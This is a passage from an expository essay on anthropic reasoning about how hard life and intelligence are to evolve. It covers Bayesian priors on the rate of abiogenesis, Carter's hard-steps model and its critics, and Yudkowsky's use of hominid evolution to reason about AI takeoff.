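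The likelihood is also nearly flat at low rates. It is 0.262 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.226 at a rate of 0.01, and below that it hardly changes. So the early date can't distinguish a rate of one per trillion years from a rate so low that Earth has the only life in the observable universe. A log-uniform prior gives every factor of ten in this flat region the same weight, so the result depends on how many of them the prior includes.

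The table shows this for log-uniform priors with the same upper limit, 10 origins per billion years, but different lower limits. Spiegel and Turner (2012), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, suggested the three lower limits, and the probabilities follow from Brewer's likelihood. At a rate below 0.1 per billion years, life would take more than 10 billion years on average to appear, and the Sun's lifetime is only about 10 billion years.

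| Lower limit (origins per billion years) | Roughly equivalent to | Probability of a rate below 0.1, before using the date | After using the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Life around one star in 200 | 50% | 34% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | Life once in our galaxy | 83% | 71% |
| 10⁻²² | Life once in the observable universe | 91% | 84% |

The date lowers the probability by 7 to 16 percentage points. Changing the lower limit on the rate moves the final answer by 50 points, and the date doesn't help us choose that limit. With no limit, the total weight of the low rates is infinite, and Brewer concluded that the data then give no credible interval for the rate.

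FIC does set a weak lower limit, since it counts against rates so low that life would probably arise nowhere. But if there are 10²² planets, each habitable for 10 billion years, this only starts to matter at about 10⁻²³ origins per planet per billion years, which is below every limit in the table.

### Even priors on the rate and on the wait

Spiegel and Turner add that intelligent observers take time to evolve, so life on our planet had to begin early enough to leave that time. When they compare very high rates with very low ones, the likelihood ratio is roughly the time in which life could have begun divided by the time in which it did begin. In their "optimistic" case, life began within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming habitable and could have begun at any point in the first 3 billion, so the ratio is 15. In their "conservative" case, it began within 0.8 billion years and had to begin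 within 0.9 billion, so the ratio is only 1.1. A ratio of 300 would require life to have begun within 10 million years, and they stress that there is no direct evidence that it did.

Spiegel and Turner's result differs from Brewer's factor of 3.3 partly because they use the date differently. Brewer's likelihood treats the date as exact, which counts against rates so high that life should have begun sooner. Spiegel and Turner treat it as the latest time life could have begun, so very high rates fit perfectly. With 0.5 and 4.5 billion years, this change alone would raise the factor from 3.3 to 9.

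They then apply the optimistic case to three priors on the rate. The first column of figures below follows from each prior's shape, with rates capped at 1,000 per billion years. The logarithmic and inverse priors also have a lower limit of 0.001.

| Prior | Probability of a rate below 1 per billion years, before using the date | After using the date |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
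| Uniform in the logarithm of the rate | 50% | 12% |
| Uniform in the inverse of the rate | 99.9% | Over 99% |

The average wait for life to arise is the inverse of the rate at which it arises. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over rates from 0 to 1,000 origins per billion years gives half of it to rates above 500, so she is almost sure that life arises quickly. Someone who spreads his belief evenly over average waits of up to 1,000 billion years gives half of it to waits longer than 500 billion years, so he is almost sure that life arises slowly. Both treat every value in their range as equally likely, but they describe the same unknown quantity in different ways, and the evidence barely changes either belief.

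Spiegel and Turner have good reason to prefer the log-uniform prior to the other two. It treats the rate's order of magnitude as unknown and gives the same result whether one thinks in rates or waiting times. But it still requires a lower limit, and as they reduce that limit, the rate they can exclude with 95 percent confidence approaches zero. They conclude that the early start of life should encourage people who hope to find it elsewhere, but not make them confident.

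### Kipping's objective prior

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) tried to remove the dependence on personal choices. He uses two unknown rates, one for the origin of life and one for the evolution of intelligence once life exists. Both events must occur within the 5.3 billion years between the first oceans and the expected end of plant life, about 0.9 billion years from now. Spiegel and Turner had tried a few fixed values for the time intelligence takes to evolve, but Kipping estimates it together with the rate for life.

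He rejects the log-uniform prior because nobody can set its lower limit objectively, and he shows that moving the limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ changes the result. His own prior is on *f*, the fraction of times that life would arise if Earth's history were repeated many times. He wants it to favour neither high nor low values, so *f* should average one half and be equally likely to fall above or below it. He chooses the *Jeffreys prior*, which is proportional to 1/√(*f*(1 − *f*)). It gives most weight to values near 0 and 1, and it covers every rate from zero to infinity without a limit. He uses the same form for intelligence.

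His main result doesn't use that prior. He compares the hypothesis that life typically arises much faster than its first evidence appeared on Earth with the hypothesis that it typically takes much longer. The likelihood ratio depends on how fast intelligence evolves, but it is lowest if intelligence evolves slowly, so he can give a minimum. Undisputed microfossils show that life began within 0.939 billion years of the first oceans, which gives a minimum of 2.8 in favour of a fast origin. If disputed carbon traces in zircon crystals are also signs of life, it began within 0.304 billion years and the minimum rises to 8.7.

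Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) updates the figure using a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the minimum to 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. Kipping notes that the new date may turn out to be wrong, and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be very rare even if life arises quickly on them.

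The result for intelligence is much weaker. The billions of years intelligence took to evolve on Earth practically rule out a rate so high that intelligence would normally appear at once. Beyond that, Kipping finds odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, compared with the whole range of possible rates. Kipping (2021) repeats the analysis in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, treating the entire path from chemistry to intelligence as one event. The most probable rate is then zero, with a 50 percent probability that the rate is below 0.26 per billion years.

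Brewer and colleagues set out a simplified version of his likelihood, which replaces *t*ₙₒw in the formula above with the length of the habitable window. It shows why the late arrival of intelligence can't settle much. If intelligence arrives 4.4 billion years into a window of 5.3 billion, a rate close to zero fits about 15 times better than a rate of 1 per billion years, but only 1.2 times better than a rate of 0.1. The likelihood is again almost flat at low rates, so it barely distinguishes Hard Intelligence from merely uncommon intelligence.

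### Whether an objective prior removes the dependence

As Kipping says, his minimum likelihood ratios don't depend on the prior on the rates. They hold for anyone who accepts his model and dates, which is a real advance. But Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, and his conclusion that a fast origin is "at least three times more likely" assumes even odds between fast and slow, which is itself a choice of prior. Someone who starts out thinking the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin should accept his ratio of 2.8 and still think they are about 350 to 1 against it.

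The Jeffreys prior on *f* is a much stronger assumption than it seems. It gives a probability of about 0.64 × √*x* that *f* is below some small value *x*. For one in 100 billion, which would make life roughly a once-in-a-galaxy event, that is about 1 in 500,000. For intelligence, the same prior gives a probability of around one in 10⁵⁰⁰ to a success rate below one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The Jeffreys prior therefore practically excludes very low rates before any evidence is considered, while the log-uniform priors in the earlier table gave them a large share of the probability.

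Kipping also considered the *Haldane prior*, proportional to 1/(*f*(1 − *f*)), which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had argued is the least informative choice. Kipping set it aside because its total weight is infinite, since at low values it behaves like a log-uniform prior with no lower limit. The Jeffreys prior needs no lower limit because it reduces the weight of very small values, but no discovery about chemistry or evolution has established how steep the reduction should be. The answer still depends on the prior, and the dependence is harder to see without an explicit lower limit to argue about.

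Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, has since shown how much the choice between two standard "uninformative" priors can change a result. He imagines a survey for chemical signs of life in which non-living processes might produce the same signs at an unknown rate. He asks how many planets astronomers would need to examine, with a positive result on every one, to have strong evidence that any of the signs come from life. The answer is 12,366 planets with uniform priors on both unknowns, and about 44 trillion with Jeffreys priors. He prefers to call such priors "diffuse" because every prior has some effect on the result.

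In the 2020 analysis, replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform prior on *f* barely changed the ratio for life, but both priors give very little weight to extremely low rates. A better test of robustness would include a prior that gives such rates substantial weight, and the answer for general intelligence would probably not hold under that prior.

### What a second case would do

Finding a second, independent origin of life would constrain the rate at which life arises far more than a better date for the first would. Spiegel and Turner consider the possibility that life also arose on Mars, within half a billion years of Mars becoming habitable. Our existence guarantees that we find life in our own past but not on Mars, so selection doesn't cancel this evidence. The likelihood is multiplied by 1 − exp(−0.5λ), the probability that life arises there in that time if the rate is λ per billion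 years. This probability is 63 percent when λ is 2 and only 5 in a trillion when λ is 10⁻¹¹.

Multiplying Brewer's likelihood by the new factor removes the flat region that made the result depend on the prior's lower limit. Under the three log-uniform priors, the probability of a rate below 0.1 falls from 34, 71 and 84 percent to about 1 percent in every case. The lower limit no longer matters because each tenfold decrease in the rate now reduces the likelihood tenfold.

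This calculation assumes that Mars and Earth share one rate, that neither planet seeded the other with life, and that Mars is a single planet chosen in advance. If astronomers searched a million planets and found life on one, they could exclude only rates well below one in a million. Brewer mentions another way to avoid depending on the prior, which is to develop a theory of abiogenesis good enough to calculate the rate from chemistry alone.

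The same reasoning applies to general intelligence. If selection cancels the evidence from Earth, a second case would be the first to provide any. Finding it on a planet chosen in advance would raise the probability that *p* is above one half from 50 to 75 percent under the uniform prior, and from 0.03 to 50 percent under the log-uniform prior.

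## What the timing and repetition of evolutionary steps add

Only one case of general intelligence is known, but even a follower of SSA who learns nothing from the fact that humans exist can learn from details that could have been different. For example, humans could have appeared earlier in Earth's habitable period, or Earth could have had no octopuses that use tools.

Shulman asks what people could have concluded if they had appeared in the first 1 percent of the period in which Earth can support them, about 55 million years out of 5.5 billion. If intelligence takes 10 million years on average, an arrival that early is almost certain. If it takes far longer than a planet lasts, the few successes are spread evenly over the period, and only 1 percent of them come that early. An early arrival would therefore have favoured easy intelligence by about 100 to 1. Humans arrived late, which must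 be evidence against easy intelligence, but the strength of that evidence is disputed.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

The physicist Brandon Carter made the argument in 1983. Intelligence took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and he put the Sun's useful lifetime at about 10 billion. The first figure depends on biology and the second on stellar physics, so he saw no reason for them to be within a factor of two. He considered three possibilities for the time intelligence typically takes to evolve: much less than the lifetime of a star, about the same, or much more.

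If intelligence typically takes much less time to evolve than stars last, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that Carter rejected this option because he could think of nothing that would have delayed evolution for so long. He also thought it improbable in advance that two unrelated processes, the evolution of intelligence and the aging of a star, would take about the same time. That left the possibility that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than stars last. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the rare ones that do must produce it before their star fails, often late in the time available. Observers would therefore see the coincidence Carter noticed between the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth and the lifetime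 of the Sun.

We can measure the strength of this argument by applying Brewer's likelihood to intelligence instead of life. Climate modellers now expect the brightening Sun to end complex life on Earth in about a billion years, so suppose that intelligence arose 4.5 billion years into a window of 5.5 billion. A rate of one origin per billion years fits that date about 16 times worse than a vanishingly small rate does, much as it did with Kipping's dates. A rate of 10 per billion years fits more than 10¹⁷ times worse. In this model, our late date practically rules out the idea that intelligence evolves quickly wherever life exists.

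The date at which intelligence arose on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is rare. A rate of 0.1 per billion years fits that date almost as well as a vanishingly small rate does, and it would produce intelligence in time on 42 percent of planets like Earth. Carter excluded such middling rates because he thought two unrelated timescales were unlikely to be nearly equal. That is a judgement about the prior, and someone who gives middling rates more weight can accept all of his dates and still expect intelligence to be fairly common.

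### Locks picked within the hour

Carter also supposed that the path to intelligence had several stages. A *hard step* is an evolutionary innovation whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter suggested two, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

The economist Robin Hanson explains how such steps behave with an example about locks in *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), an essay on why no civilisation seems to have spread through space. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual times, 0.0096 and 0.075 hours. The one-hour lock averages 0.20 hours, and the ten-hour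 and hundred-hour locks average 0.24 hours each, as does the time left at the end. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would average between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in successful attempts.

The reason is that a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in any minute of the hour. Let *n* hard steps have small constant rates λ₁ to λₙ, and let *T* be the length of the habitable window. The probability that all the steps happen in the right order by time *t* is very nearly:

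λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

Dividing this by the same expression for the whole window gives the probability that the steps were all done by time *t*, given that they were done by time *T*:

P = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The rates cancel, so among planets that succeed, the dates of the hard steps look like *n* points scattered at random over the window, however hard each step was. The average gap between neighbouring steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time left after the last step.

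The time left on Earth is therefore a clue to the number of hard steps. Hanson estimated this time at 1.1 billion years, a fifth of a 5.5-billion-year window.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of finishing with at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

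Carter settled on one or two hard steps because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. The shorter window allows more steps. Four or five fit best, but they make our date only about twice as probable as a single hard step does, so published estimates vary. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, list a best fit of four, a later estimate by Carter of five or six, and an analysis in which up to 12 steps fall within the 95 percent range. The limits also depend on the climate models. If Earth has 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of the range Mills and colleagues cite, the figure for seven steps falls from 21 to 8 percent.

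Shulman and Bostrom use this result to narrow the ways in which Hard Intelligence could be true. In this model, the time left makes it practically impossible that evolution needed hundreds of lucky breaks in a row, spread over billions of years and now hidden by an observation selection effect. But the dates don't limit how hard each step was, because a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same dates as a single step with odds of one in 10.

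### Hard steps since the split from chimpanzees

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. Suppose there were five in all, and that the last one produced us, so it has only just happened. The other four dates are then scattered at random over the preceding 4,500 million years. Our line split from the chimpanzees' about 6 million years ago, so the probability that at least one of the four falls after the split is about:

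4 × 6/4,500 = 0.5%

Two hard steps since the split are therefore very improbable. Shulman applies this reasoning to all of primate history and thinks primates are unlikely to have passed through more than one. He dates their origin to between 55 and 85 million years ago, which gives a 5 to 7 percent probability of a second hard step since then. The limit soon becomes useless over longer periods. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, and the probability that one of the four earlier steps occurred since then is 41 percent.

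The calculation gives no reason to think that the last step was easy. It assumes that the last step is recent, because observers who appear soon after that step will always find it so. The 6 million years since our lineage split from its closest surviving relatives are not the time that the step took. If the step was hard, the wait for it began when the previous hard step was complete, perhaps hundreds of millions of years before the split, and no other animal lineage took it in that time. The model is consistent with an expected wait of a trillion years for the last step, but also with the last hard step lying much further back and apes becoming human routinely.

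For AI, it matters when the hard steps occurred. As Shulman notes, engineers already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life, so a hard step early in evolution may be no obstacle to them. If there were only a few hard steps, and the origins of life and of complex cells account for most of them, few are left for the evolution of the brain.

This all assumes that a completed step stays complete. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step, for instance by killing every organism with the innovation. Intelligence would then tend to arise where later steps followed quickly, before the next catastrophe, so finding two hard steps close together would be less surprising. Shulman and Bostrom expect this correction to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe,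 because some planets will have unusually long gaps between catastrophes, and those planets have the most time to complete hard steps.

### Estimating the rates

Most researchers using Carter's model assume that the steps are hard and try to infer how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead choose four steps in advance and estimate how long each typically takes. The steps are the origins of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They give the expected wait for each step a log-uniform prior, and divide the likelihood by the probability that all four steps finish while Earth is habitable, as Brewer did for a single step.

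In a version with life, complex cells and intelligence, the prior gave a 27 percent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of success. Adding the dates lowered this to 0.2 percent, and lowered the probability of a chance better than one in 10¹² from 51 to 6 percent. Each step took hundreds of millions of years or more, which rules out the very short waits that made up much of the prior. The dates don't rule out very long waits in the same way, so most of the remaining probability goes to those.

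How much probability goes there depends on the longest wait the prior allows, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that to give even 10 percent probability to rates at which Earth had better than a one-in-ten chance, a more optimistic person would have to assume beforehand that none of the three steps takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They think this is unreasonable because a step that needs a particular combination of many independent changes could take almost any length of time. For example, a protein with 300 links would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to find its shape by random trial.

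Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences whose energy guides them to the right shape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that before life began there was no selection to provide such guidance. This reply is good for the origin of life but weaker for intelligence, which arose in animals that natural selection had been shaping for hundreds of millions of years. They mention one theory that language needed a rare combination of genetic changes that were useless separately, and another that selection built it gradually, like the eye. If something like the first theory is true, the prior should allow enormous waits for intelligence, but the dates can't help us decide whether it is true.

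Their model makes a prediction that astronomers can check. A typical red dwarf star lasts about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. By the (*t*/*T*)ⁿ rule, a planet with that much time would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely to complete two hard steps, and the advantage grows with every further step. Red dwarfs are also the most common stars, so if their planets were as habitable as ours, we should expect to find ourselves orbiting one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that red dwarf planets must be at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If climate models showed that these planets are well suited to complex life, this would count heavily against hard steps.

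### Waiting for oxygen

The constant rate is the most vulnerable assumption in all these calculations. It implies that intelligence could have evolved at any time once the earlier steps were complete, which geologists have good reason to doubt. Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that evolution produced each innovation fairly soon after Earth's environment allowed it.

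Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 percent. On these figures, Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history. Carter could not think of a reason for a long delay, and the slow rise of oxygen supplies one.

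Starting the clock later also changes the result a great deal. Suppose that intelligence could not begin to evolve until there was enough oxygen, 0.4 billion years ago, and that the window will close a billion years from now. Intelligence then arose 0.4 billion years into a 1.4-billion-year window. At a rate of one origin per billion years, three in four planets with enough oxygen would evolve intelligence before the window closed. That rate fits the timing of our origin about 1.2 times better than a vanishingly small rate does, whereas it fits 16 times worse if the clock starts with the first oceans. The later start therefore removes nearly all of Carter's evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, but it provides almost no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

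Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a similar approach. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. This made fast rates more probable, but more than 60 percent of the probability still went to rates at which intelligence has less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving. The likelihood is again nearly flat for long waits, so the 60 percent figure mostly reflects their prior.

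Besides their dates, the usual evidence that particular steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They give two reasons why an easy innovation might look unique.

One possibility is that other instances have vanished. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise it. Mills and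 colleagues say that even traces of an earlier industrial civilisation might be absent or hard to identify, though palaeontologists have hardly looked.

The other reason is that the first success may block later ones, as may have happened with humans and the other hominids. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals before the rivals' chemistry had fully evolved.

In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson defends hard steps. He grants that the environment might have delayed any one of the known steps, but objects that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The major steps are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left, as hard steps predict. He thinks this match would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

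The even spacing is weaker support for hard steps than it seems. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between the five candidates at 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, or 24 to 48 percent of the average. In Hanson's model, the standard deviation of each gap is at least 76 percent of its average, because dates scattered at random tend to bunch. The record is, if anything, more regular than we would expect from hard steps. That proves little with so few gaps, especially since people chose the candidates after seeing the record.

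Hanson's point about the time left is stronger. Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow rise of oxygen, but then one can ask Carter's question about oxygen, namely why its rise took nearly as long as the planet stays habitable. They acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, it would itself be a hard step, though a geological one. They think it more likely that oxygen was bound to accumulate once photosynthesis had begun, and that this may happen faster or slower on other planets. They may be right, but nobody yet knows how typical Earth's pace was. They propose to find out by studying the atmospheres of other planets. Oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets of sufficient age if they are right, and rare if the hard steps are real and lie early.

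Geological luck would matter a great deal to someone searching for aliens but not much to an AI forecaster, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up in an atmosphere. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the chance that the evolution of the brain included a hard step still has to be judged on grounds other than their account.

### Language as a bottleneck

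Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) try to supply such grounds in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that two transitions were much harder than the rest, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, a pair close to Carter's original one. They define an *algorithmic bottleneck* by three conditions: a system must begin to represent things by symbols, it must acquire machinery that interprets the symbols, and the symbols must help to specify or maintain that machinery.

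The genetic code is the clearest case. Genes are useless without the molecules that translate them into proteins, but cells build those molecules from instructions in genes, so one can't evolve fully before the other starts to. Prokopenko and colleagues write this as a pair of equations. The code *C* specifies the interpreter, *I* = *f*(*C*), and the living system that the interpreter helps to build preserves the code, *C* = *g*(*I*). Crossing the bottleneck requires a code and an interpreter that together satisfy both equations. They think language poses a similar problem, since words mean nothing without a community that shares rules for interpreting them, and people learn and pass on those rules largely through language.

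They then use game theory to argue that the path across may be narrow. In their models, a population can approach a shared code from some directions, but small errors or cheating push it away, as a ball rolling along a ridge tends to fall off one side, so most populations would settle for simpler signals.

If this is right, human intelligence depended on a hard step that came at the very end and that no other animal has taken. The dates are consistent with this, since with two hard steps there is a 64 percent chance of completing both with at least as much time left as Earth has. The genetic code probably appeared within the first half billion years. If it was one of only two hard steps, the chance of it appearing that early is about 11 percent, which is only weak evidence against the theory.

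Prokopenko and colleagues offer their account as a conjecture and give no rate for either transition. A problem in which two parts must fit together isn't always hard, because rough versions of both can improve side by side. For example, a few words that listeners half understand may already be useful. Unlike most lists of hard steps, the account explains how language could have been a hard step, but it isn't yet evidence that language was one.

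### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers will always find that each innovation necessary for their existence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find that it also evolved separately in other animals. When unrelated lineages evolve the same ability (*convergent evolution*), this is therefore evidence that the ability isn't very hard to evolve from where those lineages started.

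The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories and visual communication. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving complex learning and tool use from the worm can't have been exceedingly difficult on a planet like Earth.

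A calculation with invented numbers shows how this bears on intelligence as a whole. Suppose someone gives a probability of 25 percent to each of four hypotheses. One is that there was no very hard step. The other three are that there was exactly one, either in producing a nervous system that could later grow into a powerful brain, between the worm and the level of a crow, or between the crow and a human. She then learns about octopuses and crows. If the step from worm to crow had odds of one in a million, it would almost never happen outside the observers' own line, so she rules out that hypothesis. The other three rise to 33 percent each, and her probability that intelligence involved a very hard step falls from 75 to 67 percent. Shulman lists these three hypotheses as still open.

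Octopuses contribute most to this result because they separated from our line so early. Crows, elephants and humans would all have shared any luck in the basic design of the vertebrate brain, but octopuses would not. Even octopuses inherited something from the worm, though, and Shulman and Bostrom say nervous systems evolved only once. They compare the case with eyes, which have evolved in many lineages with very different structures. All of those eyes use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the lineages' common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the worm's nerve cells may likewise have made all the later brains possible, and the worm may have been extraordinarily lucky to have it.

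The dates might not reveal such luck either. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily, but that most designs can't evolve into anything like a human brain, and that the first design to appear occupies every niche and keeps out the rest. Each planet then gets only one try, and observers appear, on an ordinary schedule, only where the first design was a good one. Hanson calls this a *try-once* step. It leaves no long wait in the fossil record, so the limits on the number of hard steps don't apply to it.

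Shulman and Bostrom also question whether these animals' brains could be scaled up. Chess programs beat people at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt them to other tasks. An octopus may likewise solve problems by methods that would never reach the human level, however much evolution enlarged its brain. In that case, its abilities are evidence about how easily clever animals evolve, but much weaker evidence about how easily human-level intelligence does. Mills and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a comparative review that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other species. They regard most differences between humans and other species as matters of degree. But finding each precursor in some species doesn't show that evolution easily combines them all in one.

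No other lineage is known to have independently evolved from the intelligence of the cleverest animals to that of humans, perhaps only because humans did so first. The hard-steps model makes two separate hard steps within the last few million years improbable, but it allows for one of any difficulty.

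## Whether the abruptness of human origins is a selection effect

A hard last step might explain why intelligence is rare, but it would not explain how sudden the change was once it began. Forecasters of AI takeoff care mostly about the suddenness. How often evolution produces human-level intelligence hardly matters to these forecasters if engineers are already close to building it.

### Rare or sudden

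Intelligence could evolve gradually or suddenly, whether it is rare or common. One reason it might be rare is that, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, animals in a very deadly environment die before they benefit from learning. If nearly all environments are like that, few species will ever start evolving intelligence, however gradual the process is.

Non-hard Intelligence is both common and smooth, and Hard Intelligence is neither, so comparing only those two hypotheses can cause a large error. Someone who does so and follows SIA will become practically certain that the path is smooth, merely because the smooth hypothesis also has more observers. She should consider all four combinations of common or rare and smooth or sudden. If she starts with 25 percent on each, SIA shifts nearly all the probability away from the two rare combinations, leaving about 50 percent on "common and smooth" and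 about 50 percent on "common and sudden". Her probability that the path is smooth is still 50 percent. SSA doesn't change it either, so the dispute between the two rules matters much less here than it did for rarity.

Selection can still mislead us if the path to intelligence differs from planet to planet. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve on a planet determines how easily brains can improve later. On half of all planets, intelligence evolves so slowly that only one in ten reaches human level before becoming uninhabitable. On the other half, it evolves quickly and almost always reaches human level. Then 10 of every 11 planets with observers will be ones where intelligence evolved quickly, and their inhabitants may wrongly conclude that this is typical. This bias disappears if the path depends only on facts about intelligence that are the same everywhere. Engineers should worry about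 it most if their designs have little in common with the human brain, which may be an unusually lucky design.

### What Yudkowsky infers from hominid brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to estimate the returns on cognitive investment, or how much intelligence a given amount of further effort adds. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brains work rather than in their size. Evolution reached the human level without making brains a hundred times larger, which counts against models of AI in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

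He infers more from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Hominid brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting.

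Yudkowsky also looks for signs that progress became harder as brains improved. He places *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain about the size of an ape's, about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* 1.8 million years before us. If returns had diminished sharply, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He admits that the named fossils are arbitrary markers, so he relies more on the general record of brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires, which looks to him either linear or slightly accelerating.

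One objection is that selection on brains may have been much stronger by then, perhaps a thousand times stronger once hominids competed mainly by their wits. Fast progress would then reflect a large investment of selection pressure rather than large returns on it. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified, and thinks this could explain the acceleration. But he argues that stronger selection leaves little room for diminishing returns, because a mutation has to give some advantage to spread at all. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

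In a population of 500,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03 percent, the chance is 0.06 percent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, over a third of the generations since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Evolution would nearly have stalled if improvements to the brain had become worth that little. However, the advantage in the formula is in reproductive success, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people preferred slightly cleverer mates, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large reproductive advantages. Diminishing returns would then be hard to see in the record.

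He concludes that the difficulty of evolving intelligence did not rise sharply on the way to humans. An AI that redesigned itself would add a feedback loop, since each gain would make it better at producing the next. He expects such a system either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively. The argument needs only steady returns in the hominid record, not a jump, because the suddenness comes from feedback that no hominid had.

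### His correction for selection

Yudkowsky asks whether selection effects distort this evidence. Because hard steps tend to be spread across a planet's whole history, he infers that the few million years between *Australopithecus* and us are too short to have been a hard step. With less confidence, he extends this to the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors were as intelligent as mice. So he thinks the route from a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's was "smooth sailing" for evolution. If a selection effect is hiding a hard step that engineers would also face, he would expect many different AI systems to get stuck at the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse.

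The short interval makes a second recent hard step unlikely, but the last step could still have been hard if the wait for it began long before *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky's conclusion is better supported if only a social, tool-using animal could take that step. *Children of time* (2023), a review of fossil brains and animal cognition, estimates that such animals have existed for 100 million years at most, out of a possible 1,300 million. An extremely hard step would come in the first 100 million years only 8 percent of the time, whereas one that typically took 30 million years would come that early 96 percent of the time. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of an easy last step.

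An easy step can still be sudden. Yudkowsky corrects for selection when he asks how hard the step was, but not when he uses other features of our situation, such as our lack of rivals, as evidence about returns.

### Features that every observer would find

On the smooth hypothesis, every small improvement to the brain between apes and humans makes a species only slightly more capable. On the abrupt hypothesis, a small improvement somewhere in that range makes a species enormously more capable. A feature of human origins favours the abrupt hypothesis only if a species able to ask which hypothesis is true would be more likely to observe that feature under the abrupt hypothesis than under the smooth one.

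Our civilisation is young, which makes our rise look sudden. A species starts to study its origins soon after it invents science, so the first generations to do so will always find that their science is new. They will also find that it developed faster than their bodies evolved, because people can pass on an invention within a lifetime, while a useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread. Both findings are expected on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

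We also seem to be the first species on Earth to build a civilisation. If an earlier species had built one and survived, its members would probably be asking this question instead of us. If an earlier civilisation had died out, we could still have evolved, but we have no clear reason to expect such a civilisation more under one hypothesis than under the other.

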